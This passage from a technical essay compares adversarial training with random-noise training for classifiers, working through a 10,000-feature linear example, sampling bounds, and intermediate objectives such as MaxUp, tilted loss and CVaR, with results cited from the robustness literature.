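The first-order formula can be checked against the exact logistic loss. In the 10,000-feature example, an input with the average margin of 3 has a loss of 0.049, and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is 4.74. At ε = 0.06, the formula gives a maximum of 0.049 + 0.06 × 4.74 = 0.33. The true maximum, at a margin of −3, is 3.05, about nine times as high. The formula underestimates the maximum because it uses only the slope at the starting point, while the logistic loss becomes steeper as the margin shrinks. At ε = 0.001 the formula is much more accurate, giving 0.0533 against a true value of 0.0536.

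At ε = 0.06, however, the expansion for noise is still very accurate. It predicts that the loss increases by 0.000027, and the neglected terms are tiny because noise typically moves the margin by only 0.035. An expansion can therefore be accurate for the average at a value of ε that is too large for the maximum. With larger noise, the average also depends on further derivatives. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) extended Bishop's result to include them in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*.

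Both formulas are inaccurate whenever the noise is large enough to reach a kink. For example, the ReLU function max(0, s) has zero slope and zero curvature at s = −0.01, so both formulas predict no change. If s can move by up to 0.06 either way, the true maximum is 0.05 and the average under uniform noise is about 0.01.

Whether a gradient penalty can replace adversarial training in a deep network seems to depend on ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, and found about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability with each method. But their test attacks could change each value by only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) states that gradient penalties had not been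 shown to give good robustness against strong attacks, and that the link between small curvature and robustness was better established.

Training can also make the first-order formula less accurate. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that adversarial training introduced misleading curvature near the data points, so one-step attacks produced harmless changes. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures this error as the largest gap between the loss and its first-order approximation over the perturbation set. After adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps, the loss surface was jagged and accuracy under the strongest attack was 0%. Two-step training that penalised the gap reached 44.5%. But when robust training succeeds, the formula should become more accurate. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), both gradient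 penalties and three-step adversarial training reduced a normalised measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude compared with standard training.

### Adding one strong feature

So far we have compared the two objectives on a fixed classifier. To see which classifier each one selects, we can add the reliable feature that Tsipras and colleagues include, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Their general setting has d weak features with mean ηy. A classifier that uses only the weak features exceeds 99% accuracy when η is at least 3/√d, which for d = 10,000 is the 0.03 used here. They set ε = 2η, which is just enough for an attack to give each weak feature the same distribution as in the other class.

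With unlimited data and no weight penalty, logistic regression gives each feature the weight that matches its evidence for the label. This weight is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the strong feature and 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 for each weak feature. Noise training raises the variance of each weak feature from 1 to 1.0012, which reduces its weight to 0.0599. It barely changes the weight of the strong feature.

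Under adversarial training, a weak feature with positive weight w adds an average of 0.03w to the margin, but the ε‖w‖₁ term subtracts 0.06w, leaving an average net contribution of −0.03w. Because the logistic loss is convex and falls as the margin grows, removing an independent contribution with a negative mean always lowers the average loss. A negative weight would be worse, so the best weight is exactly zero. The strong feature has size 1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and it receives a weight of about 2.99.

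| | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the strong feature | 2.94 | 2.99 |
| Weight of each weak feature | 0.06 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.95% | 95% |
| Noise accuracy | 99.95% | 95% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0.5% | 95% |
| Average loss under noise | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Average of the largest loss | 15.5 | 0.22 |

The outcome depends on ε as well as on taking the maximum. If ε were 0.02, each weak feature would still make a positive net contribution, and adversarial training would keep it with a weight of roughly 0.02. Adversarial training drops the weak features once ε reaches their mean of 0.03.

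Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a different loss, the soft-margin support vector machine loss, with unit-length weights. Their theorem requires η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 for 10,000 features, so it doesn't directly cover the numbers used here. Under its conditions, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both when the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time.

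The paper also proves a limit for every classifier, linear or not. If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and ε is at least 2η, adversarial accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy. This limit follows from the data distribution, so more training data can't remove it.

The task is artificial, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that separated MNIST 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training restricted to the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, which supports the view that robustness here depends on the choice of features.

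Two objections limit what the example proves about images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shifted points in a two-feature version of the task are not proper adversarial examples. After a shift of 2η, the weak features have the distribution of the other class, so the original label may no longer be correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because near-identical images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. Both objections concern how closely real data resemble the task. The calculation still shows that the two objectives can select very different models from the same data.

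### The maximum as an upper bound

For fixed weights, the largest loss over the perturbation set is an upper bound on the average loss under any noise that stays within the set. This bound does not guarantee that adversarial training is also a good way to train for noise.

Minimising an upper bound on the average loss guarantees only that the average is no higher than the bound, and a model with a higher bound may have a much lower average. In the table above, adversarial training brings the bound down to 0.22, and its average loss under noise is 0.20. Noise training reaches an average loss of 0.002, but its bound is 15.5, so anyone who chose a model by the bound would reject it.

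The bound is more useful when nobody knows the distribution of changes in advance, because it holds for every distribution on the set. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the bound to poisoned training data, in which someone has altered each input by at most ε to mislead the learner. Each original input lies within ε of its altered copy, so the largest loss within ε of the altered inputs is an upper bound on the ordinary loss over the originals. Adversarial training on the poisoned data lowers that bound and doesn't require knowing how the data was poisoned.

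The bound does not cover Gaussian noise, even when that noise is harmless. Gaussian noise with the same variance as the uniform noise in the example exceeds 0.06 in magnitude in about 8% of features, so practically every draw over 10,000 features falls outside the ℓ∞ box. Yet it affects the margin as little as the uniform noise does.

Training can also use a lower bound on the average loss. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, replace the average loss under Gaussian noise with the loss of the average output, which is lower or equal when the loss is convex. They approximate this loss without drawing noisy copies. They report that in most of their experiments, the method improved robustness to noise more than adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the training set did. A low lower bound does not guarantee a low average, so the evidence for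 the method comes from those experiments.

### Adversarial training as an average over the worst distribution

A maximum over points can also be written as a maximum over probability distributions. Let Q be any distribution on the perturbation set Δ. For each example,

max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) = max over Q of E over δ ∼ Q of ℓ(x + δ, y)

No average can exceed the largest value in the set, so the right side is at most the left. A distribution that puts all its probability on a worst change reaches that value, so the two sides are equal. If several changes tie for the largest loss, Q can divide its probability among them in any proportion.

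Adversarial training therefore also minimises an expected loss, under whichever distribution gives the current model the highest expected loss on each example.

Only one expansion has a first-order term because the average of g · δ under any distribution Q is the dot product of g and the mean of δ, and uniform noise has mean zero. In the example, the worst distribution always subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, so it has no randomness and its mean depends on the label. Noise with mean zero could not reproduce this effect by having more variance within the same box. Even if each entry were +0.06 or −0.06 at random, which is the largest variance the box allows for such noise, the margin's extra standard deviation would be only 0.06.

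Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to the data as a whole by minimising the highest expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. One way to define the set uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which lets probability move from each input only to points within ε. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the highest expected loss over that set equals the expected loss after the worst change to each input, a result it credits to Gao and colleagues. *Adversarial flows* (2024) states the equivalence for classification with a distance that lets inputs move but keeps labels fixed.

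Other definitions of distance give a different problem. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) penalise the adversary for the distance it moves the data instead of limiting how far each input can move. An attack can therefore move one input further than another if the extra loss outweighs the extra penalty. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats ordinary adversarial training as a special case of this wider family of problems, and notes that optimising over whole distributions is often intractable.

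### When the two objectives coincide

With the weights fixed, an example's average loss equals its maximum loss when the loss is constant over the perturbation set. If the loss is continuous and the noise can reach every part of the set, the two are equal only in this case. For the linear classifiers above, a constant loss requires a weight of zero on every feature that can change.

The objectives can select the same model under a weaker condition. If the model that minimises the average objective has the same loss across the perturbation set, its largest loss equals its average loss. No other model has a lower average loss, and a model's largest loss is never below its average, so this model minimises both objectives. This can happen when the allowed changes affect only information that a good model would ignore, such as overall brightness when it is unrelated to the label. In the 10,000-feature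 task the condition fails, because ignoring the weak features raises the average loss from 0.002 to 0.20.

Linear regression has a less obvious case, in which the loss does vary over the set but the solutions still match. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the largest squared error is

r² + 2ε|r| · ‖β‖₂ + ε²‖β‖₂²

Suppose the inputs have mean zero and every prediction is below its target, so every residual is positive. The average of |r| is then the average target, which doesn't depend on β. The terms added to r² therefore depend on β only through its ℓ2 norm, and they grow with it. Ridge regression penalises the same norm, so a suitable penalty gives the same weights, and noise with the matching variance produces exactly that penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove equivalences with ridge regression and the lasso for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, when there are more data points than parameters.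 The strengths must also match, and the noise variance that reproduces a given ε depends on the data. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends insights from such linear models to kernel methods, which can fit curved functions.

Adversarial training and ridge regression differ when ε is large and when it is small. Once ε passes a finite threshold, adversarial training sets all the weights to zero, while ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero. When there are more parameters than data points, ℓ2 adversarial training returns the same solution across a range of small ε, namely the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit every training point exactly. The residuals stay at zero because the term 2ε|r| · ‖β‖₂ has a kink at r = 0. The noise training objective has no such kink, and any positive noise variance leaves some error on the training points.

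## Why random draws miss the worst perturbation, and when they do not

Noise training usually draws a new change each time an image appears, so a long run can include thousands of changes per image. More draws raise the chance that the model trains on a change close to the worst one, but in the 10,000-feature task that chance remains practically zero.

### The chance of drawing a harmful change

Take again the linear classifier that gives each weak feature a weight of 0.01, and an input with the average margin of 3. Under uniform noise with ε = 0.06, each feature moves the margin by a random amount between −0.0006 and 0.0006. A draw causes an error only if these 10,000 shifts add up to −3 or less. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms can stray so far from its mean. For n terms with mean zero, each confined to an interval of length c,

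P(sum ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (nc²))

With n = 10,000, c = 0.0012 and t = 3, the bound is e^(−1250), or about 10^(−543). The true probability is even smaller, because the inequality uses only the range of each term.

The worst perturbation lowers the margin by 6, and extra random draws approach that very slowly. The noise moves the margin with a standard deviation of 0.035, and the largest drop among N draws grows roughly in proportion to √(ln N). That drop is typically about 0.11 for a thousand draws, 0.17 for a million and 0.21 for a billion.

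In one dimension, sampling works well. If the loss rises steadily towards one end of the interval from −ε to ε, a uniform draw has a 5% chance of coming within 10% of the worst value. The chance that 59 draws all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 draws are enough for 95% confidence.

For any weight vector of length 1, uniform noise at ε = 0.06 changes the margin with a standard deviation of 0.035, however many features there are. But when the weights are spread evenly over d features, an attack can lower the margin by up to 0.06√d, which is 0.06 for one feature, 3 for 2,500 features and 6 for 10,000.

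Under an ℓ∞ limit, how close random draws come to the worst effect therefore depends on how many features the classifier relies on. If a classifier uses only one of 10,000 features, a random draw still comes within 10% of the worst effect 5% of the time.

### How far away the nearest error is

The same comparison works with ℓ2 distances. For the classifier with 10,000 equal weights, the error nearest to the average input is at distance 3. A typical noise draw is longer, with length 3.46, but it is almost parallel to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

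Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out in general how the distance an input must move in a random direction before its label changes compares with the shortest distance that changes it. In d dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction moves the input only about 1/√d towards a flat boundary, so the input must move about √d times as far as it would on the shortest path. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55.

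They also studied an attacker who chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/m). An attacker who can search a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too small to see. A small amount of optimisation therefore achieves far more than many random draws.

Fawzi and colleagues extended these results to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. This condition is strict for a purely random direction, since on CIFAR-10 it requires a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times the distance from the input to the boundary. In tests on four deep networks, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. But the tested subspaces had at least 1% of the input space's dimensions, so these results support the formula for mixed changes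 better than the formula for purely random ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to noise from other distributions and reports that its bounds also predict the behaviour of deep image classifiers well.

A related result gives the probability of an error for noise of a fixed size. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance a from an input, and the noise is uniform over an ℓ2 ball of radius r, with r at least a. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a draw crosses the boundary with probability at most

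½ (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2)

With r fixed at ten times a, this bound is about 0.3 in 100 dimensions and one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image.

Sutton and colleagues compared random and adversarial changes on networks they had trained to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes. For each test image, they recorded the shortest change along the loss gradient that caused an error. This attack succeeded on a median of 90% of correctly classified images across nine pairs of classes. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. At least one random change caused an error on 0.17% of these images when the changes were up to twice as long as the attack, on 2.6% when they were up to five times as long, and on 41% when they were up to ten times as long.

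These networks resisted random changes much better than attacks, but much less than the formula predicts. If the boundary is flat, 2,000 draws at ten times the length of the attack should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. One possible reason for the gap is that the recorded attacks were not the shortest, since each tried only a single direction. If the true distance were half the recorded one, the bound would rise to about 1% per draw, and 2,000 draws could easily include an error. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

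Random noise can still reveal errors in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues describe two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, with the boundary between their flat faces. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the chance that noise causes an error falls exponentially with the dimension. If the halves touch, the chance stays above a positive constant in any dimension. This is because most of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face in high dimensions, so the typical distance to the boundary shrinks as fast as the component of the noise that points towards it. Random testing misses nearby errors only when typical inputs are some distance from the boundary, as they are in an accurate classifier with a sizeable margin.

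### How many noisy copies a classifier needs

The results so far concern a classifier that has already been trained. Training on random copies might still produce a better one, because fitting all the copies leaves fewer places to put the boundary. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, asked how many copies this takes. They study how small the geometric margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest original training example, can be for a linear classifier that fits the augmented data perfectly.

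With d or fewer added points, some classifier that fits all the data still passes through an original example, so its geometric margin is zero. With d + 1 well-chosen points, every classifier that fits all the data has the largest geometric margin the original data allow. But choosing those points requires knowing the best classifier in advance, so this is impractical.

For random copies, Rajput and colleagues draw each change uniformly from a sphere of radius r. With N copies in total, the guaranteed geometric margin is, with probability at least 95%, no more than

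r · √((2 ln N + 6) / d)

On data with the dimension of CIFAR-10, a million copies guarantee a margin of at most about 10% of r. Guaranteeing half of r would take more than 10^165 copies. If the noise is only as large as the target margin, the number of copies must grow exponentially with the dimension.

A random perturbation of length r in d dimensions has a component of only about r/√d in any given direction, but multiplying r by something close to √d makes that component as large as the desired margin. Rajput and colleagues prove that with suitably enlarged noise, about d² copies of each example guarantee a constant fraction of the best geometric margin. In 3,072 dimensions, r can be almost 14 times the best margin, and the guaranteed margin is a little under a quarter of the best one. Much larger noise mixes the two classes. With one example per class and a radius of about 15√d times the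 best margin, almost certainly no linear classifier fits all the copies.

The number of copies is polynomial but still large. Making d² copies of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would produce almost 500 billion images. The guarantee covers even the worst classifier that fits the data, and a training algorithm may find a better one with far fewer copies. Rajput and colleagues extend the results to some non-linear classifiers that give one label to everything between nearby training points of the same class, but deep networks are not guaranteed to do this.

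Sutton and colleagues tested noise training on deep networks directly. They added uniform noise to the CIFAR-10 images during training, with three different ranges, and tested each network without noise. Averaging their test results over the nine pairs of classes gives:

| Training noise per pixel value (0-to-1 scale) | Clean accuracy | Correctly classified images open to attack | Average length of the attack |
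|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| ±1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Training with noise of ±1, which can move a pixel value across its entire range, lowered clean accuracy by nine points and left the share of vulnerable images unchanged. Successful attacks needed slightly larger perturbations on average, but Sutton and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact. The experiment attacked only correctly classified images, so it left out more of the images near the boundary for the less accurate networks, which misclassified more of them.

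The share of vulnerable images is a crude measure here, because the attack could be up to 5 units long, ten times the ℓ2 limit that RobustBench uses. The average length is more informative, and it shows no benefit from mild noise. These lengths are upper limits on the true distances, because the attack tries only one direction per image. The experiment shows that this form of noise training helped little, but it included no adversarially trained networks for comparison.

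### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random and adversarial failures are closely connected. They consider the error set, which is all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Noise accuracy depends on how often noise moves an input into this set, and adversarial accuracy depends on how far the clean input is from the nearest point in the set.

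For a linear classifier, the first quantity determines the second. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ below one half. The nearest error then lies at distance

a = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, there must be an error at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical draw of that noise has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often these models fail in noise.

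This agrees with the sampling calculation for the 10,000-feature classifier. For an input with a margin of 3, Gaussian noise with σ = 1.29 causes errors 1% of the time, and the formula correctly gives a distance of 3. An engineer can therefore infer that the classifier is vulnerable to small changes by measuring its errors under very large noise. At the earlier noise level, a standard deviation of 0.035 per feature, errors are far too rare to measure.

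A deep network's error set may have any shape, so Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which, if Gaussian noise lands in a set with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of that set. The distance is greatest when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so among classifiers with the same error rate in noise, noisy inputs are furthest from errors for those with a flat boundary.

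The inequality gives how rare errors on noisy inputs must be before those inputs are safe from small attacks. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy image can be at least 0.5 from every error only if the error rate is below three in ten million. For a distance of 1, the rate must be below 10^(−23), which is too low to confirm with any practical number of random tests.

The inequality concerns noisy images, so Ford and colleagues tested the relationship for clean images experimentally. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line that a flat decision boundary predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model departed most from that line, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

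The prediction can be poor for a single image. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph received the label "miniature poodle", which gives a predicted distance of 0.246 to an error with that label. PGD found such an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

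Ford and colleagues therefore expect that reducing errors in noise will also move errors further away, and vice versa. Their models partly support this. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on tolerated noise and adversarial training on distance.

Despite this connection, noise training is not a reliable defence, partly because the isoperimetric inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and a defence requires a lower limit. Frequent errors in noise imply that an error is close, but errors can also be close when they are rare in noise. A narrow region of errors can come very close to a clean image and still have a negligible chance of containing a noisy copy.

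Even with a flat boundary, lowering the error rate at a fixed noise level brings diminishing returns in distance to the nearest error. At an error rate of 1%, that distance is 2.33σ. Cutting the rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, increases it only to 4.75σ. At that rate, a thousand noisy copies of an image will almost never include an error for training to correct.

Increasing σ is more effective, because at a fixed error rate the distance grows in proportion to σ. The solution is the same in the linear theory, where the noise must be many times as large as the margin it is meant to produce. Rajput and colleagues likewise read Ford and colleagues' results as showing that success was limited and that robustness to attacks requires noise of particularly high variance. Such noise can hide details that the classifier needs, so its size is limited in practice.

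### Changes with only a few parameters

Random draws are more useful when a few numbers describe every allowed change. A rotation combined with a shift needs only three: the angle, the horizontal displacement and the vertical displacement. Such a change can alter every pixel of an image, but the search has only three dimensions.

A uniform random draw has a 0.05³, or one in 8,000, chance of landing within 10% of a particular extreme value in all three parameters at once. It takes about 24,000 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one landing there, and a grid search would take fewer trials. Finding an error is usually easier than finding the worst change. If 10% of the allowed transformations fool the model, ten draws have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%.

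*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared random augmentation with worst-of-10 training on such changes. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

Random augmentation made the networks more robust to the worst rotation and shift than standard training did, and worst-of-10 training made them more robust still. Gradient-based search worked less well than trying many transformations, because the loss had many local maxima even in three dimensions.

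Random augmentation can therefore provide some worst-case robustness when the draws cover the perturbation set, but coverage may not be enough. Training on the average loss can regularly include harmful transformations and still leave the network vulnerable to them, because the harmless ones dominate the average. Worst-of-10 training samples ten transformations from the same distribution but trains only on the most damaging one.

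### Training on the worst of m random draws

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general training method. For each example, it draws m random changes and minimises the largest of the m losses. With m = 1, this is ordinary random augmentation. The draws can come from any augmentation scheme, including noise, crops and rotations. Each copy needs a forward pass, but only the copy with the largest loss needs a backward pass.

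For small noise, choosing the worst draw restores the first-order term g · δ, where g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The average removes this term, but its largest value over several draws is usually positive. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Gong and colleagues prove that the expected largest loss is

ℓ(x, y) + c‖g‖₂ + terms of order σ²

where c lies between 0.23σ√(ln m) and 1.41σ√(ln m). MaxUp therefore penalises the length of the gradient, as one-step adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit does.

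With pixel noise, MaxUp has the same kind of penalty as adversarial training, but it is so much weaker that MaxUp remains much closer to the average. For m = 4, c is about 1.03σ. A 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a typical Gaussian draw has a length of about 388σ. An adversary allowed a change of that length could raise the loss by about 388σ‖g‖₂, to first order. The worst of four draws gives about 0.3% of that increase, and the worst of a million would give only 1.3%.

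A mild penalty suits MaxUp's main purpose of improving accuracy on clean images. Gong and colleagues argue that PGD loses clean accuracy because it searches much more aggressively. Their ImageNet experiments combined MaxUp, at m = 4, with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Adding MaxUp to CutMix raised clean accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% for ResNet-50 and from 79.83% to 80.26% for the deeper ResNet-101. The most accurate network they tested improved from 85.57% to 85.80%.

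These gains are small, though they appeared on every network in the comparison. The gradient-penalty theorem may not explain them, because it covers small Gaussian changes centred on the original image, and a CutMix patch is neither small nor centred in that way. A simpler explanation is that CutMix has far fewer random choices than pixel noise, so four draws can differ enough in difficulty for the hardest to be worth selecting.

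## Objectives between the average and the maximum

MaxUp moves from the average towards the maximum by training on the worst of several random draws for each example. Other methods combine the losses from all the draws, with a setting that controls how much the high losses count. They replace only the average that noise training takes over each example's draws, and still average over examples.

Rice and colleagues use the L^q norm of the loss:

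( E over δ ∼ P of ℓ(x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

Raising each loss to the power q gives large losses more weight in the average, and taking the q-th root returns the result to the original scale. When q = 1, the result is the ordinary average.

The tilted loss does something similar with exponentials:

(1/t) · log( E over δ ∼ P of exp(t · ℓ(x + δ, y)) )

It approaches the average as t approaches zero. Robey and colleagues trace it to *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020).

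Robey and colleagues themselves propose a quantile of the loss. They choose a fraction ρ of random changes to disregard, and minimise the smallest number u for which

P( ℓ(x + δ, y) > u ) ≤ ρ

With ρ = 5%, at least 95% of random changes give a loss of u or less. If the loss counts errors, an example fails when more than 5% of random changes cause a wrong prediction. This gives ρ a plain meaning, which q and t lack.

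Quantiles are hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of the changes, and it can be written as a minimum over a threshold α:

CVaR = min over α of [ α + (1/ρ) · E over δ ∼ P of max(0, ℓ(x + δ, y) − α) ]

CVaR is never lower than the quantile, and it is the tightest upper bound that is convex in the losses. At ρ = 1 it equals the average, whereas the quantile does not generally equal the average at any fixed ρ. Robey and colleagues state that the quantile equals the average at ρ = ½ when the noise distribution is symmetric, but the distribution of the losses must be symmetric too. For example, if the loss is δ² and δ is uniform between −1 and 1, the median loss is 0.25 and the average is 0.33.

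At the other end, as q or t grows without limit or ρ falls to zero, all four objectives approach the essential supremum. This is the lowest level that the loss has zero probability of exceeding, and it can be lower than the maximum. Suppose a classifier is wrong at only one point in the ℓ∞ box, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1, but uniform noise has zero probability of landing on that point, so the essential supremum is 0. The two are equal when the loss is continuous, as cross-entropy is for a continuous network, and the noise can reach every part of the perturbation set, because a high loss at one point then means high losses nearby.

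### Ten losses combined seven ways

Suppose ten random changes to an image give nine losses of 0.1 and one of 2.0. Each objective's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten losses, and the weights depend on how the objective combines the losses. The last column of the table gives the share of the parameter update that comes from the change with a loss of 2.0.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the loss of 2.0 |
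|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 10% |
| Quantile, ρ = 20% | 0.10 | 0% |
| L² norm | 0.64 | 69% |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.05 | 50% |
| Tilted loss, t = 5 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| L¹⁰ norm | 1.59 | over 99.9% |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 100% |

The CVaR entry is the mean of the two highest losses, 2.0 and 0.1. The formula gives the same result at α = 0.1, since 0.1 + (1/0.2) × 0.19 = 1.05. The quantile is below the average here because it does not depend on the size of the highest 20% of losses, which include the one harmful change in ten. CVaR includes that change, which is a practical reason for training on CVaR as well as a mathematical one.

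These objectives respond very differently when the harmful change becomes rarer. If it occurs once in a million draws and the two loss values stay the same, the L¹⁰ norm is 0.50, five times the ordinary loss of 0.1. The tilted loss at t = 5 falls to 0.103, and CVaR at 20% is 0.1 to four decimal places. To come within 10% of the maximum, the L^q norm would need q of about 131 and the tilted loss would need t of about 69.

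In high dimensions, harmful changes can be far rarer than that. For the 10,000-feature classifier with equal weights, under uniform noise at ε = 0.06, the worst 1% of draws lower the margin by at least 0.081 and by 0.092 on average. The worst one in a million draws lower it by about 0.17, both at least and on average, while an attack lowers it by 6.

The loss of a linear classifier always rises as the margin falls, so its 1% quantile is the logistic loss with the margin reduced by about 0.081‖w‖₂. Adversarial training instead reduces the margin by 0.06‖w‖₁. With equal weights on the weak features, the quantile objective has the same effect as lowering each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to 0.0292. Because the mean is still positive, training keeps these features, whereas adversarial training drops them. On this task, ignoring only 1% of the changes therefore gives nearly the same model as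 noise training.

### Estimating the objectives

All of these objectives are defined by averages over P, but a small random sample may estimate them badly. Suppose a harmful change with a loss of 2.0 occurs once in a thousand draws, and every other draw has a loss of 0.10. The true L¹⁰ norm is then 1.00. A sample of 100 draws misses the harmful change about 90% of the time and gives an estimate of 0.10. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is 1.26.

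Rice and colleagues deal with this by path sampling, which gradually shifts the draws towards changes with high losses. For a number s between 0 and q, they define a distribution over changes whose density is proportional to

ℓ(x + δ, y)^s · P(δ)

At s = 0 this is the original noise, and as s rises, changes with high losses become more likely. The procedure takes evenly spaced values of s from 0 to q, draws one change for each one, and returns the geometric mean of the resulting losses.

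A short calculation shows why the geometric mean gives the L^q norm. Let z(s) be the average of ℓ^s under the original noise, so the L^q norm is z(q)^(1/q). The derivative of log z(s) is the average of log ℓ under the shifted distribution. Integrating this derivative from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the L^q norm. The norm is therefore the exponential of an average of logarithms, which is a geometric mean.

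In the ten-loss example, the loss of 2.0 has probability 10% under the shifted distribution at s = 0, 69% at s = 1 and 98% at s = 2. Most draws for q = 10 therefore pick the harmful change, and the geometric mean approaches 1.59 as the number of draws grows.

For a real image, there is no list of losses to sample from, so Rice and colleagues draw perturbations using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This sampler treats the current perturbation as a moving particle with momentum and uses the gradient of the log loss to push it towards higher losses. A random acceptance step keeps the samples consistent with the target distribution. If the particle hits a wall of the ℓ∞ box, it bounces off.

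So an accurate estimate at large q requires gradients of the loss with respect to the input, as PGD does, and many of them. With m draws and L movement steps per draw, one estimate takes m × L gradient computations. Rice and colleagues therefore present the method mainly as a way to evaluate models, and acknowledge that the computation and tuning it requires make it less practical for training.

Estimators that take less compute use only random draws. If a method draws 20 changes per image during training and none is close to a particular harmful change, it can't account for that change, whatever the values of q, t or ρ.

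### Training on the worst fraction of draws

Robey and colleagues' algorithm for CVaR uses random draws. For each batch, it gives every example j its own threshold αⱼ and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw M random changes for each example and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of those losses that are at least αⱼ, and subtract η · (1 − share/ρ) from αⱼ, where η is a step size. The threshold rises if more than a fraction ρ of the losses reach it and falls if fewer do.
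3. Repeat the first two steps T times, with new draws each time.
4. Update the model's weights using only the changes whose loss is above the threshold, dividing their summed gradient by ρM.

When the threshold converges, about a fraction ρ of the draws have losses above it, and the model trains on those draws. Finding the threshold is a convex problem for any network, unlike the search in PGD, because it involves adjusting a single number rather than the input.

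Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and η = 1, and found little benefit from T above 10. They say the algorithm needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. The pseudocode makes this doubtful, since even one round takes 20 forward passes per image and ten rounds take 200, while ten-step PGD takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

### Why the cost in accuracy vanishes

The main theoretical argument for this approach is that ignoring even a tiny fraction of perturbations removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Robey and colleagues prove this for two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, where ε is less than ‖μ‖₂. An input counts as a failure if more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause an error.

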